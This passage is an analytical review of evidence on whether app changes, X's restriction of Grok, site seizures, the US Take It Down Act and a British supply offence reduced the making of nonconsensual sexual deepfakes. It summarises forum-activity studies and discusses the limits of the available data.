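- In October 2025 one nudification company gave itself the right to end rewards and cancel users' credits. In the groups that Medeiros and colleagues studied, mentions of its app fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits.
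- After X restricted Grok, ISD counted more than 33,000 public requests to change a woman's appearance in February 2026 and more than 15,000 in March, well below the January peak. Publicity was fading too, and users could make requests privately elsewhere.

This evidence suggests that many people respond to small changes in convenience or reward, as one would expect if most users are casual, but none of it measures the number of images.

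Seizing a website shuts down the source of the images, but search results from the site can remain. Almost four months after authorities seized one domain in June 2026, Shultz and colleagues still found search results from it for ten members of the European Parliament. They recommend that search engines remove all results from seized domains. That would spare the women some humiliation, even though the dead links can't be used to make new images.

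### The closure of a large deepfake site

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. A week later one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes shut down, saying an essential supplier had withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened afterwards on three other forums.

To estimate what would have happened without these events, they combined activity from each forum's other pornographic sections, weighting the sections so that the combined activity matched the deepfake section's as closely as possible before 28 April. They then compared the two over the following 23 weeks.

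| Forum and measure | Average weekly difference |
|---|---|
| First forum, deepfake posts | +737 |
| First forum, newly active contributors | +111 |
| Second forum, AI-generated posts | +103 |
| Second forum, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 |
| Second forum, posts tagged as fakes | +17 |
| Second forum, celebrity posts | −65 |
| Third forum, posts on the request board | +3,294 |

The differences for fakes and celebrities were within the range the researchers found when running the same test on unrelated sections. The other differences were larger than those in any unrelated section, although the third forum had only nine usable sections for comparison. That forum had also been offline for 11 days in April. The rise on the first forum began in March, before either event.

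Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity elsewhere. But former users of the closed site probably cannot account for all of the increase. That site averaged roughly 130 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), while the first forum alone gained 737 a week. The closed site may have been busier near the end, and posts on the two sites may not be equivalent. Even so, something else probably also drove the growth. Better image models are an obvious candidate, since they would increase activity in deepfake sections without much affecting other pornography. The study is therefore good evidence that activity on these forums did not fall, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure made it rise.

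The number of people making fakes elsewhere can also rise while the total falls sharply. Suppose 90 people make fakes through a website and 10 make them at home. The website closes, 60 of its users give up, and the other 30 learn to run a model themselves. The number making fakes at home rises from 10 to 40, while the total falls from 100 to 40. A researcher who saw only the home users would conclude that the closure had backfired. To judge its effect, the researcher would also have to count the people who stopped.

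### Separating private computers from services

The available data don't show how many synthetic intimate images people made on private computers and how many came from services. Cui and colleagues' detector estimates which model produced a picture, but the same open-weight model can run on a laptop or on a website's server. Hawkins and colleagues' download counts don't separate the two either, since a single download by a website operator may serve thousands of customers. Counts of website visits cover services, but no equivalent count exists for private computers.

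Even skilled users sometimes use hosted services. On the board where experienced users favoured running models themselves, the hosted service Grok accounted for 12.9 per cent of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion.

Surveys of young people have a wider reach but do not fill this gap. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school, and another in which 13 per cent of British teenagers had experienced such an image. Neither figure shows which tool made the images. Victims often could not tell, because the picture may look the same whichever computer produced it. Police who examine an offender's devices could record whether he had used a website, an app or a model of his own.

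Researchers could use the British supply offence to measure the effect of a law on services. On 1 April 2026, about three months before the offence came into force, 163 of ISD's 181 websites were accessible from the United Kingdom. The ten busiest had received about 3.1 million visits from there from December through February. Repeating both counts would show whether British users had lost access to these sites or stopped visiting them, though some may have hidden their location or moved to a model on their own computer.
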